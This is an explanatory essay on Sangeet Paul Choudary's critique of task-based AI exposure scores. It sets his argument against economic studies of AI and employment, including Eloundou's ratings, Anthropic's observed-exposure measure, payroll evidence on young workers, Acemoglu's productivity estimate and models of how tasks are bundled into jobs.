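# Sangeet Paul Choudary's critique of task-based analyses of AI and jobs

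## How exposure studies score jobs, and how well the scores predict employment

Sangeet Paul Choudary writes about the economics of technology platforms and, more recently, about AI at work. He co-wrote *Platform Revolution* and wrote *Reshuffle* (2025). Play Podcasts lists him as founder of Platformation Labs and a senior fellow at UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business. He argues that asking which tasks AI can perform is the wrong way to predict its effect on jobs. He says AI changes the systems in which tasks have value, so tasks appear and disappear, jobs are split up and recombined, and the gains may go to someone other than the worker.

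A task is a unit of work activity, such as drafting a contract clause. AI automates a task when it performs the task in place of a person, and augments it when it helps a person perform it better or faster. In *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'*, Choudary (2025) attacks "task-based thinking", the assumption that AI can affect a job only by automating or augmenting its tasks. He argues that eight fallacies lie behind the popular slogan "AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will", but he doesn't attribute any of them to a named piece of research.

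Economists have nonetheless built a large literature on the question Choudary rejects. They list the tasks that make up an occupation, judge whether AI could perform or speed up each one, and average the answers into an exposure score. Applying Choudary's argument to these scores goes beyond what he wrote. It is a natural extension, but it has to start from what the scores measure, because the economists who built them already concede a fair amount of his argument.

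### From a task list to a score

Most studies of American jobs begin with O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists about twenty tasks for each occupation. One task listed for gambling cage workers is "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons." The version used for the best-known scores covered 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks.

Those scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which set the method that most later work follows. Human annotators and an early version of GPT-4 each judged whether a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone would save that much time, 0.5 if it would need additional software built on top of it, and 0 otherwise. The humans and GPT-4 gave the same rating about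 two-thirds of the time on single tasks and agreed much more closely on whole occupations. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because annotators could easily understand it.

An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task ratings. If a job has ten equally weighted tasks, of which four rate 1, two rate 0.5 and four rate 0, the ratings add up to 5, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.5. Different mixes of tasks can produce the same score. A job with ten tasks that all need extra software also scores 0.5, and so does a job in which a chatbot could speed up five tasks and do nothing for the other five.

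An occupation's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. For their occupation averages, Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. In the example, the score rises to 0.625 if only the four tasks rated 0 are supplemental, and falls to 0.375 if only the four tasks rated 1 are.

The main result was that around 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half. The second figure depends heavily on the 0.5 weight given to tasks that a language model could do only with added software. When the human raters left those tasks out, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed, compared with up to 49% when they counted those tasks in full.

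### Adding actual use

A rating of what AI could speed up doesn't show whether anyone uses it. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a measure called observed exposure to narrow the gap between potential and actual use. It combines the O\*NET task lists, the 2023 ratings, and logs of Claude conversations and software traffic that Anthropic matches to O\*NET tasks. The logged queries date from August and November 2025, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

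A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it at least 0.5 and enough work-related Claude traffic involves it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) gives the traffic cut-off as 100 observations. A task that qualifies gets full weight if people hand it over to Claude entirely and half weight if they use Claude as an aid, with mixtures in between. The average then weights each task by its share of working time. In the ten-task job above, six tasks are rated at least 0.5. Suppose that three of the six have enough traffic, that people hand two of them over entirely and use Claude as an aid for the third, and that all ten tasks take equal time. Observed exposure is then 2.5 divided by 10, or 0.25, half the original score.

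Theoretical and observed coverage differ widely even where AI use is heaviest. In computing and mathematical occupations, Anthropic put theoretical coverage at 94% of tasks and observed coverage at 33%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had no observed exposure. Some of the gap arises because people don't use AI for tasks rated as exposed. For example, the 2023 ratings mark authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic found no one using Claude for this in its logs.

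Observed exposure is still partly a theoretical measure, since a task rated 0 in 2023 can never count, however much people now use AI for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a hybrid score of this kind cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption. In Anthropic's earlier data, only about 3% of Claude use fell on tasks rated 0, so the measure probably left out little use then. It should leave out more as models take on work that the 2023 raters thought they could not do.

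Massenkoff and McCrory then looked for effects in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Since late 2022, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had not risen detectably compared with workers who had no exposure. Their method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point, so the result rules out a large rise in white-collar unemployment but not a small, gradual one. However, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. This drop was barely statistically significant and did not appear among older workers. The young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, gone into other occupations or returned to school.

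### The evidence on young workers

Payroll records provide much larger samples. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure score and followed headcounts from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

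Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall is the study's main figure, and it was 15% a year earlier. It arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them.

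Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. This limits the exposure score's value as a predictor, because a 23-year-old and a 50-year-old in the same occupation have the same score even though their prospects diverged.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude data to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where it mostly complements the worker. Young workers' employment fell where automation was common and stayed flat or rose where complementary use was common. By design, the 2023 score does not distinguish between the two uses.

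Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, and their own results give the strongest reason to doubt that it did. With no controls, young workers' employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation roughly halves the difference to 9.1 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Exposed occupations employ graduates, so a weak job market for young graduates would produce much the same pattern even without AI. But they point out that education could equally be the channel through which AI affects employment, and they find a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree.

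A second doubt is about timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses the same 2023 scores and finds that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. The payroll data also show more and less exposed occupations diverging before late 2022, especially around the pandemic, though by November 2022 the exposed ones had returned to about their earlier relative position. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the gap. That explanation has held up less well, because controlling for interest-rate exposure barely changes the gap, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

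The pattern is less clear outside the United States. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports that the measured economic effects in Denmark were below 1%. Within the United States, the divergence is sharper in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys.

The 2023 scores seem to have identified in advance a set of occupations where entry-level hiring later went badly, for reasons still in dispute. They have been much less informative about workers over 25. They are also weak general predictors. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Morgan Frank and co-authors in which no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well and some scores were negatively correlated with others.

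### How much depends on the measure

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) tested how much the estimated effect of AI exposure on employment depends on the AI platform that supplies the usage data. It compared ten versions of an exposure score, built from Anthropic's consumer and business channels at different dates and from Microsoft Copilot, and kept the rest of the analysis the same, using a census survey panel of 13.1 million person-year observations. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9, and switching from Anthropic's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign every time.

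Computing and mathematical occupations are overrepresented on these platforms. They account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of business ones. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the scores to match the actual workforce, the employment estimate shrank by 42% for Copilot and by 93% for the Anthropic-based measure, which left the latter indistinguishable from zero. Reweighting also cannot account for workers who have lost their jobs to AI, because they no longer appear in the logs.

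This objection applies to observed exposure and to the split between automating and complementary use, but not to the 19% figure, which uses the 2023 ratings and no platform data. A language model produced those ratings, which is a separate weakness. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same rules and tasks to three newer models and got average exposure levels that differed by a factor of 3.6. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. County-level employment estimates ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on which model did the rating.

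The 2023 ratings are also out of date, because they are based on chatbots much weaker than current systems, which can browse the web, plan, and work through a sequence of steps in ordinary office software. Mouchel and colleagues therefore had seven openly available models re-rate all 18,796 O\*NET occupation-task pairs in 2026, with a current system in mind. Without supporting material, the average task score rose from 0.348 in 2023 to 0.465. When the raters also received news and research passages, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to find the step that takes up most of a task's time, the average was 0.311, below the 2023 level.

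Most of the disagreement concerns tasks that need extra software. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the combined class for those needing added software or image capabilities; the newer raters, with the supporting material, put between 12% and 24% there and usually found more tasks that AI could speed up directly. How many workers count as exposed then depends on how much credit that class gets, as Mouchel and colleagues' recalculation makes clear:

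| Weight on tasks needing added software or vision | Workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Same, 2026 ratings with supporting material |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

No data can settle the right weight. It is a decision about how much of a possible future to count as present.

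Occupations' rankings are more stable than their scores, which matters because the payroll study uses the scores only to sort occupations into groups. At the usual weight, the version of Mouchel and colleagues' new index calibrated to Claude usage ranks occupations much as the 2023 scores did, with a correlation of 0.92. Some occupations' scores still changed a lot, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86.

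The high correlations depend heavily on physical tasks, however. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three recent models rate 17,951 occupation-task pairs using its own rubric, and the results correlated with the 2023 scores at about 0.91 to 0.92. When tasks that the models judged physically infeasible were removed, the correlation dropped to between 0.38 and 0.43. Roofers score as less exposed than copywriters on both the old and new measures, but the two sets of scores match much less closely among the office jobs that most of the argument is about.

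### What exposure does not mean

None of the main authors presents an exposure score as the share of a job that will disappear. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact that does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them, and they do not predict when anyone will adopt AI. Mouchel and colleagues write that "Exposure is not displacement, realized adoption, or a forecast of wages." People often leave out these warnings when they repeat the scores. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, observes that people hear the word "exposure" and conclude that the job is about to disappear.

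One caveat that Eloundou and colleagues gave in 2023 is close to Choudary's complaint. They doubted whether an occupation can be broken down entirely into tasks, noted that some tasks depend on others, and accepted that their analysis would largely fail if the breakdown misrepresents how people work. Lund and colleagues add that a fixed task list cannot show how AI changes which tasks exist or rearranges the workflow around them. O\*NET revises its lists, but a score computed in 2023 is still based on the list used at the time.

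Early evidence suggests that the work within exposed jobs is changing. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since the arrival of language models, workers with high AI exposure and adoption have become less likely than other groups to find or switch jobs. These workers also switch between activities within their existing jobs noticeably more than before.

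## How a changed system changes which tasks matter

Choudary's first claim is that the task list behind an exposure score depends on the conditions people work under, and that AI changes those conditions. He argues this in "The fugu guide to jobs in a world of AI", a May 2025 post in his newsletter, *Platforms, AI, and the Economics of BigTech*. He writes that every role in an organisation exists to resolve a constraint, a scarcity or difficulty that holds up work. People build a workflow around the constraint, and when a technology removes it, they can redesign the workflow. Tasks that only served the old constraint then lose their purpose, however well people perform them, and new tasks appear around whatever is scarce next.

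Choudary (2025), in *The 'bento box' guide to the Reshuffle of professional services*, applies this to auditors, lawyers and insurers. He names four constraints behind their work: people read slowly and one thing at a time, the evidence sits in documents, checks are periodic and rely on samples, and the data comes in incompatible formats. Auditors, for example, test a sample of a client's transactions because nobody could check them all. If software can check every transaction as it happens, skill at drawing a good sample matters very little, even though no machine has taken over that task, and somebody has to decide which of the anomalies the software flags deserve action. An exposure score would rate the sampling task by how much faster AI could do it, but that speed is irrelevant if nobody needs a sample.

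Choudary finds eight fallacies behind the slogan "AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will". They concern automation versus augmentation, productivity gains, static jobs, competition between "me" and "someone using AI", workflow continuity, neutral tools, the stable salary and the stable firm.

The automation-versus-augmentation fallacy is the assumption that a task stays valuable whether it is automated or augmented. In an interview for The OSVerse's *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy*, Choudary traces this assumption to earlier mechanisation, when engineers used machines for some of the steps in a predefined sequence. Much knowledge work has no such sequence. Someone analysing a market works out the steps along the way, so there may be no fixed step for a machine to take over.

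The workflow-continuity fallacy is the belief that the steps in a workflow will stay the same and only get faster. A firm that believes this can spend heavily on speeding up a step that a redesigned workflow would not include.

The stable-firm fallacy is the belief that a company can add AI like a feature, without changing its organisation. Choudary's best-developed example is from cloud software. Adobe moved its design programs to the cloud and to subscriptions but kept the file as the unit of work, so designers still passed copies around and somebody had to reconcile the versions. Its rival Figma stored each button, icon and type style centrally and let several people edit a design at once. Teams using Figma largely stopped having to reconcile versions, but they now had to decide who could change a shared component.

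### Ports and typists

The shipping container is Choudary's main historical example. Before it, sea freight was slow and arrival times were hard to predict. Standard box sizes, together with a single contract covering road, rail and sea, made transit times reliable, so firms held less stock. Factories in one country could then supply assembly lines in another, and companies could specialise in components instead of making everything themselves. Singapore sped up customs clearance, connected its port to road, rail and air transport, and sold shippers reliability, while Liverpool lost its importance. In Choudary's account, a dockworker who had worried about cranes might then have found that the whole port had lost business.

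Dockworkers were right to worry about cranes, though. A crane that lifts a sealed box does the work of a gang of men carrying sacks and crates, so even the ports that gained trade needed far fewer workers per ton. Dockworkers saw this coming, and in 1960 their union on the US West Coast signed an agreement that let employers bring in labour-saving machinery in return for job and pension guarantees. An exposure study in 1955 would have correctly scored dock work as highly exposed. Choudary calls port automation a small footnote in the history of global trade. That may be fair for trade, but it poorly describes what happened to dock employment, and he doesn't say how many jobs went to machines and how many to rival ports.

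The 1955 study also couldn't have shown that dockers in Liverpool would do worse than dockers in Singapore, since both did the same tasks. And it would have left out factory workers, whose tasks didn't change when they began to face distant competitors. The factory workers are better evidence for Choudary's claim than the dockers he leads with.

The later causal links in his account are weaker. Toyota developed just-in-time production in Japan with suppliers close by, so the container probably helped extend the method over long distances rather than creating it. Choudary himself credits both the container and information technology for the specialisation that followed.

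His second example is the typist. Before word processors, a mistake could mean retyping a whole document, and firms paid for people who typed quickly and accurately. Word processors made mistakes easy to correct, which removed most of the reason to pay for accuracy. Typists had assumed that those who learned the new machines would outcompete those who didn't, but office workers began to type their own documents, and typing no longer justified a full-time role.

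Word processors eliminated most of the typist's retyping, which is ordinary automation. First drafts still had to be typed, but that work moved from typists to managers, lawyers and other people with keyboards. A score based on whether word processors could halve the time for a typist's tasks would have ranked typists near the top, so this example does not show that task analysis picks out the wrong occupation. But the score would not have shown that typing would move to other occupations.

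### Why Choudary calls AI a coordination technology

Choudary argues that the technologies people call AI have two economic effects: they increase the capacity to perform work, and they reduce the cost of coordinating it. He thinks people overestimate the first and underestimate the second, and his comparison with the container rests on the second. Coordination costs are the hours people spend reaching a shared understanding when information is spread over emails, chat threads, spreadsheets and specialised tools, and they multiply when work crosses departments or companies. AI can read each party's information in whatever form it comes and combine it into a shared picture.

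Shipping companies had to agree on box sizes before containers could move freely between ships, trucks and trains, and agreement was hard to reach. If AI can translate between incompatible systems, firms could work together without first agreeing on a standard, which Choudary calls "coordination without consensus". The reorganisation might then come faster than it did with containers.

AI can also make coordination worse. CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't* reports Choudary's view that every efficiency gain from AI creates new coordination costs. If AI speeds up marketing but not sales, the handoffs between them break. The two positions are compatible if firms benefit only by redesigning the whole workflow, which many may never do. Choudary supports the coordination claim with analogies and business cases, not with measurements of coordination costs before and after firms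 adopt AI. The claim also covers only part of the problem, because some information is deliberately hidden rather than scattered. A supplier may hide its costs to get a better price, and AI that is better at reading spreadsheets won't make the supplier reveal them.

### A task-based model in which tasks come and go

Exposure scores are based on a fixed list of tasks. Task-based economic models can let that list change, and the best-known one, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, does. In their model, output comes from many tasks, each of which either people or machines can perform. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) adopts this framework with AI as the machine, so firms compare the cost of AI with the wage for each task and choose between them.

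Suppose production takes 100 tasks, firms spend the same amount on each, and people perform 60 of them. Labour then receives 60% of income. If machines take over ten more tasks, labour's share falls to 50%, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement. Production also becomes cheaper, so output grows and firms want more people for the remaining tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that total demand for labour can rise or fall, depending on which effect is stronger. If ten new tasks that people do better than machines then replace ten old machine-run tasks, labour's share returns to 60%, an effect called reinstatement. Reinstatement may not keep pace with displacement, and according to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that innovation skewed towards substitution can hold down both wages and productivity growth.

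In the 2018 version of the model, *The Race between Man and Machine*, each new task replaces the oldest one. Choudary's complaint that task-based thinking overlooks tasks appearing and disappearing is therefore wrong about this model, although it is valid for a score computed from a fixed list of tasks. However, the model represents new tasks only as a quantity, without specifying what they are, who will do them or which old tasks they make pointless. Choudary tries to supply these details with his constraints, which an economist could accept without giving up the model.

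### Acemoglu's estimate, and what it leaves out

Choudary's objection is stronger against one particular use of the model. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (circulated in 2024, published in 2025), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each.

He started from the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, which give an exposed share of 19.9%, according to *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Only some exposed tasks are worth automating within the decade, and Envisioning, a technology newsletter, gives his final share as about 5%, or roughly a quarter of the exposed tasks. He took the saving to be 27% of labour costs, an average from early studies of call-centre agents and writing tasks. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of the work. Multiplying these figures (0.05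 × 0.27 × 0.57) gives a productivity gain of about 0.8% over ten years. His figure for GDP is slightly higher, about 1%, because a more productive economy also invests more.

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, a result about how a productivity change in one part of an economy affects total output. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) illustrates it with a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending. If the technology's productivity falls by 10%, total output falls by 2%, a fifth of 10%.

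The theorem holds for small changes, even if firms respond by rearranging production. Firms that have already arranged production about as well as they can gain almost nothing by rearranging it after a small change, so the calculation can ignore that gain. After a large change, the old arrangement may be far from the best one, and the gains from a new one can be substantial. An economist using this method on the container in 1956 would have multiplied freight's share of costs by the expected saving. The result would have included the gain from cheaper shipping but left out most of the gain from moving the factories.

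Later work has mostly changed the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* projected a productivity gain of 175% per task from its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, and applied it to the full 19.9% of tasks that are exposed. The result is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20%, which is about 26 times the earlier figure. The larger gain per task multiplies the estimate by about 6.5, and counting every exposed task instead of a quarter of them multiplies it by another 4.

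This rerun also uses the formula well outside the range where it is reliable. For small changes, a productivity gain and a cost saving are nearly the same number. But a worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 36% of the original time, a saving of 64%. Using 64% in the formula gives a result of about 7% instead of 20%. The formula doesn't determine which result is right, and neither includes any effect of reorganisation.

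*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) draws attention to Acemoglu's contrary assumption that firms will automate easy-to-learn tasks first, so returns should shrink as AI reaches harder ones. That was a reasonable reading of experiments with 2023 chatbots, but it looks weaker as AI systems take on harder work.

Acemoglu doesn't claim that counting tasks covers everything. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) reports that, in his account, the total effect depends partly on the creation of new tasks, and adds that gains may stay limited if organisations don't change. Choudary would agree with the second point. An estimate of about 1% is close to what Choudary should expect from an economy full of firms that commit the workflow-continuity fallacy.

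### Economists who started from the system

Economists made the system-level argument decades before *Reshuffle*. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) recounts that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described general-purpose technologies in 1995 as engines of growth whose effect depends on complementary innovation in the sectors that use them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later argued that such technologies may at first bring weak productivity figures, because firms have to redesign processes and reorganise work before the gains appear.

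The standard example is the electrification of factories, where early adopters often installed electric motors but kept a layout designed around one central steam-driven shaft. The economic historian Paul David used it in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and Choudary uses it to explain why established companies struggle. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb came closest to Choudary's position in *Power and Prediction* (2022), which distinguishes AI that improves one step of an existing process from AI that brings benefits only if the whole system changes.

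Choudary extends this argument from firms and national productivity to the individual worker. The economists mostly used it to explain why gains arrive late, while he uses it to tell people which of their tasks will still matter, which is much harder to know.

### Predicting before the event

Choudary chose the container and the typist as examples when their outcomes were already known. In *Predicting AI job exposure*, technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) describes a case with the opposite outcome. Calculating machines, mainframes and spreadsheets automated accounting over a century, yet the number of accountants kept rising. In the late 1970s, VisiCalc, the first widely used spreadsheet program, let accountants finish month-long projects in a few days.

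Cheap office software removed an expensive constraint for both typists and accountants at about the same time. For typists it was slow correction, and for accountants it was slow calculation. Typing dwindled as an occupation, while accounting grew. A method for foreseeing the effects of technology has to identify the constraint that matters in advance. It is easy to say in hindsight that clients never really paid accountants for arithmetic. Evans partly explains the difference: when analysis became cheap, people wanted far more of it, and of different kinds, and new regulation added further demand. Neither factor appears in a list of an accountant's tasks or in Choudary's account of constraints.

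Evans is most useful on changes that start outside the job. The internet destroyed the local monopoly on classified advertising that had paid for journalism, but did little to change what made someone a good journalist. Taxi drivers would probably not have appeared on any 2005 list of occupations exposed to smartphones. Evans, who worked in the mobile industry then, recalls constant talk about location data but nobody suggesting that it could change the nature of the taxi business. These cases support Choudary's criticism of exposure scores, but they also give reason to doubt that a better framework would have predicted these changes. Evans concludes that specific predictions this early will be right only by luck.

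Choudary is more optimistic. His example in the fugu guide is the chef licensed to prepare fugu, a poisonous pufferfish. Refrigerated transport made rare fish ordinary, and he says diners then placed more value on the one skill refrigeration could not supply, though he gives no prices to show it. He advises workers to look for the new constraint that AI creates rather than for tasks AI can't do, because looking for such tasks puts them in a race against an improving machine. Yet the new constraints he names are a radiologist's clinical judgement and a lawyer's ability to spot a model's mistakes, and he expects these to last because AI is "not very good at figuring out" the broader context. That is a forecast about which tasks AI can perform, and it can go out of date for the same reason an exposure score can.

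In his essay on professional services, Choudary takes more of a risk by naming the tasks in advance. If he is right, sampling, annual audit cycles and the long hours of junior document review should shrink as continuous checking spreads. But he acknowledges that regulators wrote their rules around the old constraints, and that the law protects an auditor's final sign-off whatever the software can do. Some tasks could therefore continue after they have lost their purpose, because the law still requires someone to perform them.

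## Why the same exposure can change two jobs differently

Choudary argues that a job can disappear even if every task in it survives. He describes jobs as "artifacts of organizational design" that exist because somebody has to manage a particular set of interactions, decisions or dependencies. If a firm no longer needs anyone to manage them, it has no reason to give the job's tasks to one person, even if it still wants each task done. He calls the belief that jobs are fixed, and that AI only changes how people do them, the static-jobs fallacy.

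Choudary uses basketball as an example of rebundling. Teams used to fill five fixed positions, each with a predictable bundle of tasks. The point guard ran the offence, for instance, and the centre protected the rim. Then analysts showed that three-point shots yield more points on average than mid-range ones and that spreading players out improves the attack. Teams began to reward abilities that cut across the old positions, so players used much the same skills in more fluid roles. The example illustrates rebundling well, but it can't show a job disappearing, because the rules keep five players a side on the court, whereas an employer who redraws five roles may find that three people can fill them.

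The word "design" may also suggest too much intention. *Assembling Jobs*, a field study of how tasks end up in particular jobs, found that many people influence this, partly by falling back on existing ideas and partly just by doing the work. It also found that no single organisation controls the process. Some tasks may therefore be part of a job even though putting them there never solved a coordination problem.

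Choudary criticizes task-based analyses for treating a job's list of tasks as fixed, but he also uses tasks as his unit of analysis. "Every job is a bundle of tasks," he wrote in *AI won't eat your job, but it will eat your salary* (February 2024), and some tasks stay in the bundle only because separating and delegating them would cost too much. Economists who study job boundaries start from almost the same idea.

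In the same essay, Choudary argues that AI agents can combine tasks to reach a goal, as well as carry them out. An agent is software that breaks a goal into tasks, does them and adjusts the plan as it goes. With earlier technology, a person had to combine the machine's tasks with their own, which was a reason to keep a person in charge however many tasks the machine took over. If Choudary is right, rating tasks one at a time understates what agents can replace.

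### Two jobs with the same score

To show why the spread of exposure across a job matters as well as the average, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, while technology makes machines cheaper for each task by a different amount. They assume that machines can replace labour within a task more easily than one task can stand in for another. The effect on what the job pays is then roughly

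change in log earnings ≈ A × m + B × V

where m is the average improvement in the machines across the job's tasks and V is its variance, the average squared distance from m. A is normally negative, because firms want fewer people in a job as machines get better at all of it. B is positive, because workers can move their time to the tasks that machines have not taken, and it grows as moving gets easier. Employment changes in the same direction as earnings.

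The task ratings can stand in for how much the machines improve in two of the earlier ten-task jobs that score 0.5. In the first job, every task rates 0.5, so the variance is zero. In the second, five tasks rate 1 and five rate 0. Each rating is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance is 0.5 squared, or 0.25, the highest possible at that score. The loss from the first term is the same for both jobs, but only the second job has a gain to set against it, because its worker can put the time freed from five tasks into the other five. The first worker has no untouched task to move to.

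Hampole and colleagues tested this with about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job postings from publicly traded firms. They extracted descriptions of AI uses from the profiles and counted a task as exposed when it closely resembled one of those uses. Because growth may itself lead firms to adopt more AI, they predicted each firm's adoption from the growth in AI staff at the companies it usually hires from. An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14%, while the same increase in dispersion raised it by about 8%. Both increases together would reduce the share by roughly 6%. But firms that used AI also grew, and the overall effect on employment was small.

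The data end in 2023, before generative AI had spread far. Much of the AI in use then did narrow work, such as forecasting fraud, and did not affect the rest of a job. A chatbot that is moderately useful for nearly everything in an office job would make that job more like the first of the two and weaken the offsetting effect.

### Neighbouring tasks

The average and variance of a job's exposure don't capture the order of its tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a sequence of tasks and ask which neighbouring ones a firm will hand to AI as a single chain. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three as a chain, leaving the data scientist to check only the draft. Because a chain needs only one check, a firm may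 give AI a task that a person does better if AI does the neighbouring tasks well.

Suppose the five exposed tasks in the second job come one after another, AI gets each right 95% of the time, a check takes 20 minutes, and a failed run starts again. The whole chain can be checked once at the end. It succeeds 77% of the time, so checking takes about 26 minutes on average. If the exposed tasks alternate with human ones, each needs its own check, and the average total is about 105 minutes. At 60% reliability, checking the chain would take more than four hours, while separate checks would take less than three. Long chains therefore become worthwhile only once AI is reliable enough, so a firm may reorganise suddenly after years of small improvements.

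Demirer and colleagues compared AI use with the order of tasks. They took that order partly from business processes that practitioners had documented and partly from a language model's ordering of O\*NET tasks. They found that AI performs neighbouring tasks together far more often than would happen by chance. AI also performs fewer of the exposed tasks when they are scattered, even when the share of exposed tasks is the same.

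The model's chains are a close formal counterpart to Choudary's agents, except that a person still checks the end of each chain. The model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Chains remove skilled work from a job, which makes it cheaper to give one person more to do, but they can also make it cheaper to divide the work among several people.

### What holds a job together

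*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) starts from the observation that employers pay for jobs, not tasks. In its model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one of them or take it over while a person does the other. Which happens depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks. If separation is cheap, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over the task and narrows the job. The usual losses from automation then follow if demand for the product is inelastic enough, meaning that a lower price brings in few extra sales. If separation is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI improves the worker's performance without replacing them.

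In *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano names three things that make a bundle strong. The first is unpredictable demand. A call about a simple bug can reveal a much harder problem with the customer's account, and a manager at a customer service firm in Hangzhou told Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu that constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much. The second is that doing one task can help a worker do another better. A radiologist, for example, reads a scan better after talking to the patient. The third is that when several contributors produce one result, it is hard to tell who caused a failure, so clients and regulators want a person who is responsible for the whole result.

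Garicano's clearest contrast is between accountants and bookkeeping clerks. A 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation, yet US government statisticians expect employment in those jobs to grow by 5% over the decade to 2034, while employment of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls by 6%. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which a firm can easily separate from other work, while accountants apply tax law to a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on. Travel agents also had a weak bundle, and their employment is more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. Those who remain have moved towards planning expensive, personalised trips.

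Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said ten years earlier that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, and the field is persistently short of staff. An ageing population accounts for part of the demand for staff, so the shortage does not prove that the bundle protected the job.

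Most of these judgments were made after the outcome was known, including Choudary's about the container and the typist. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), good research on which bundles of tasks will survive is still lacking.

Garicano and Choudary agree more than they seem to. In the talk that Markus' Academy summarises, Garicano says the real threat to workers is unbundling. If coordination costs fall, AI will do more of the tasks and leave little of the job. If Choudary is right that AI lowers those costs, some of today's strong bundles will weaken. For example, handing a caller from AI to a human agent would be easier if the AI also passed on a full account of the problem. Lower coordination costs would do much less to weaken an accountant's bundle where a bank wants the accountant's signature.

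### When the boundaries move

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) asks why particular tasks form one job. In his model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Giving an expert easy tasks wastes expensive time, but a lower-paid worker who takes over those tasks has to reconstruct the earlier work. Job boundaries fall where these two costs balance.

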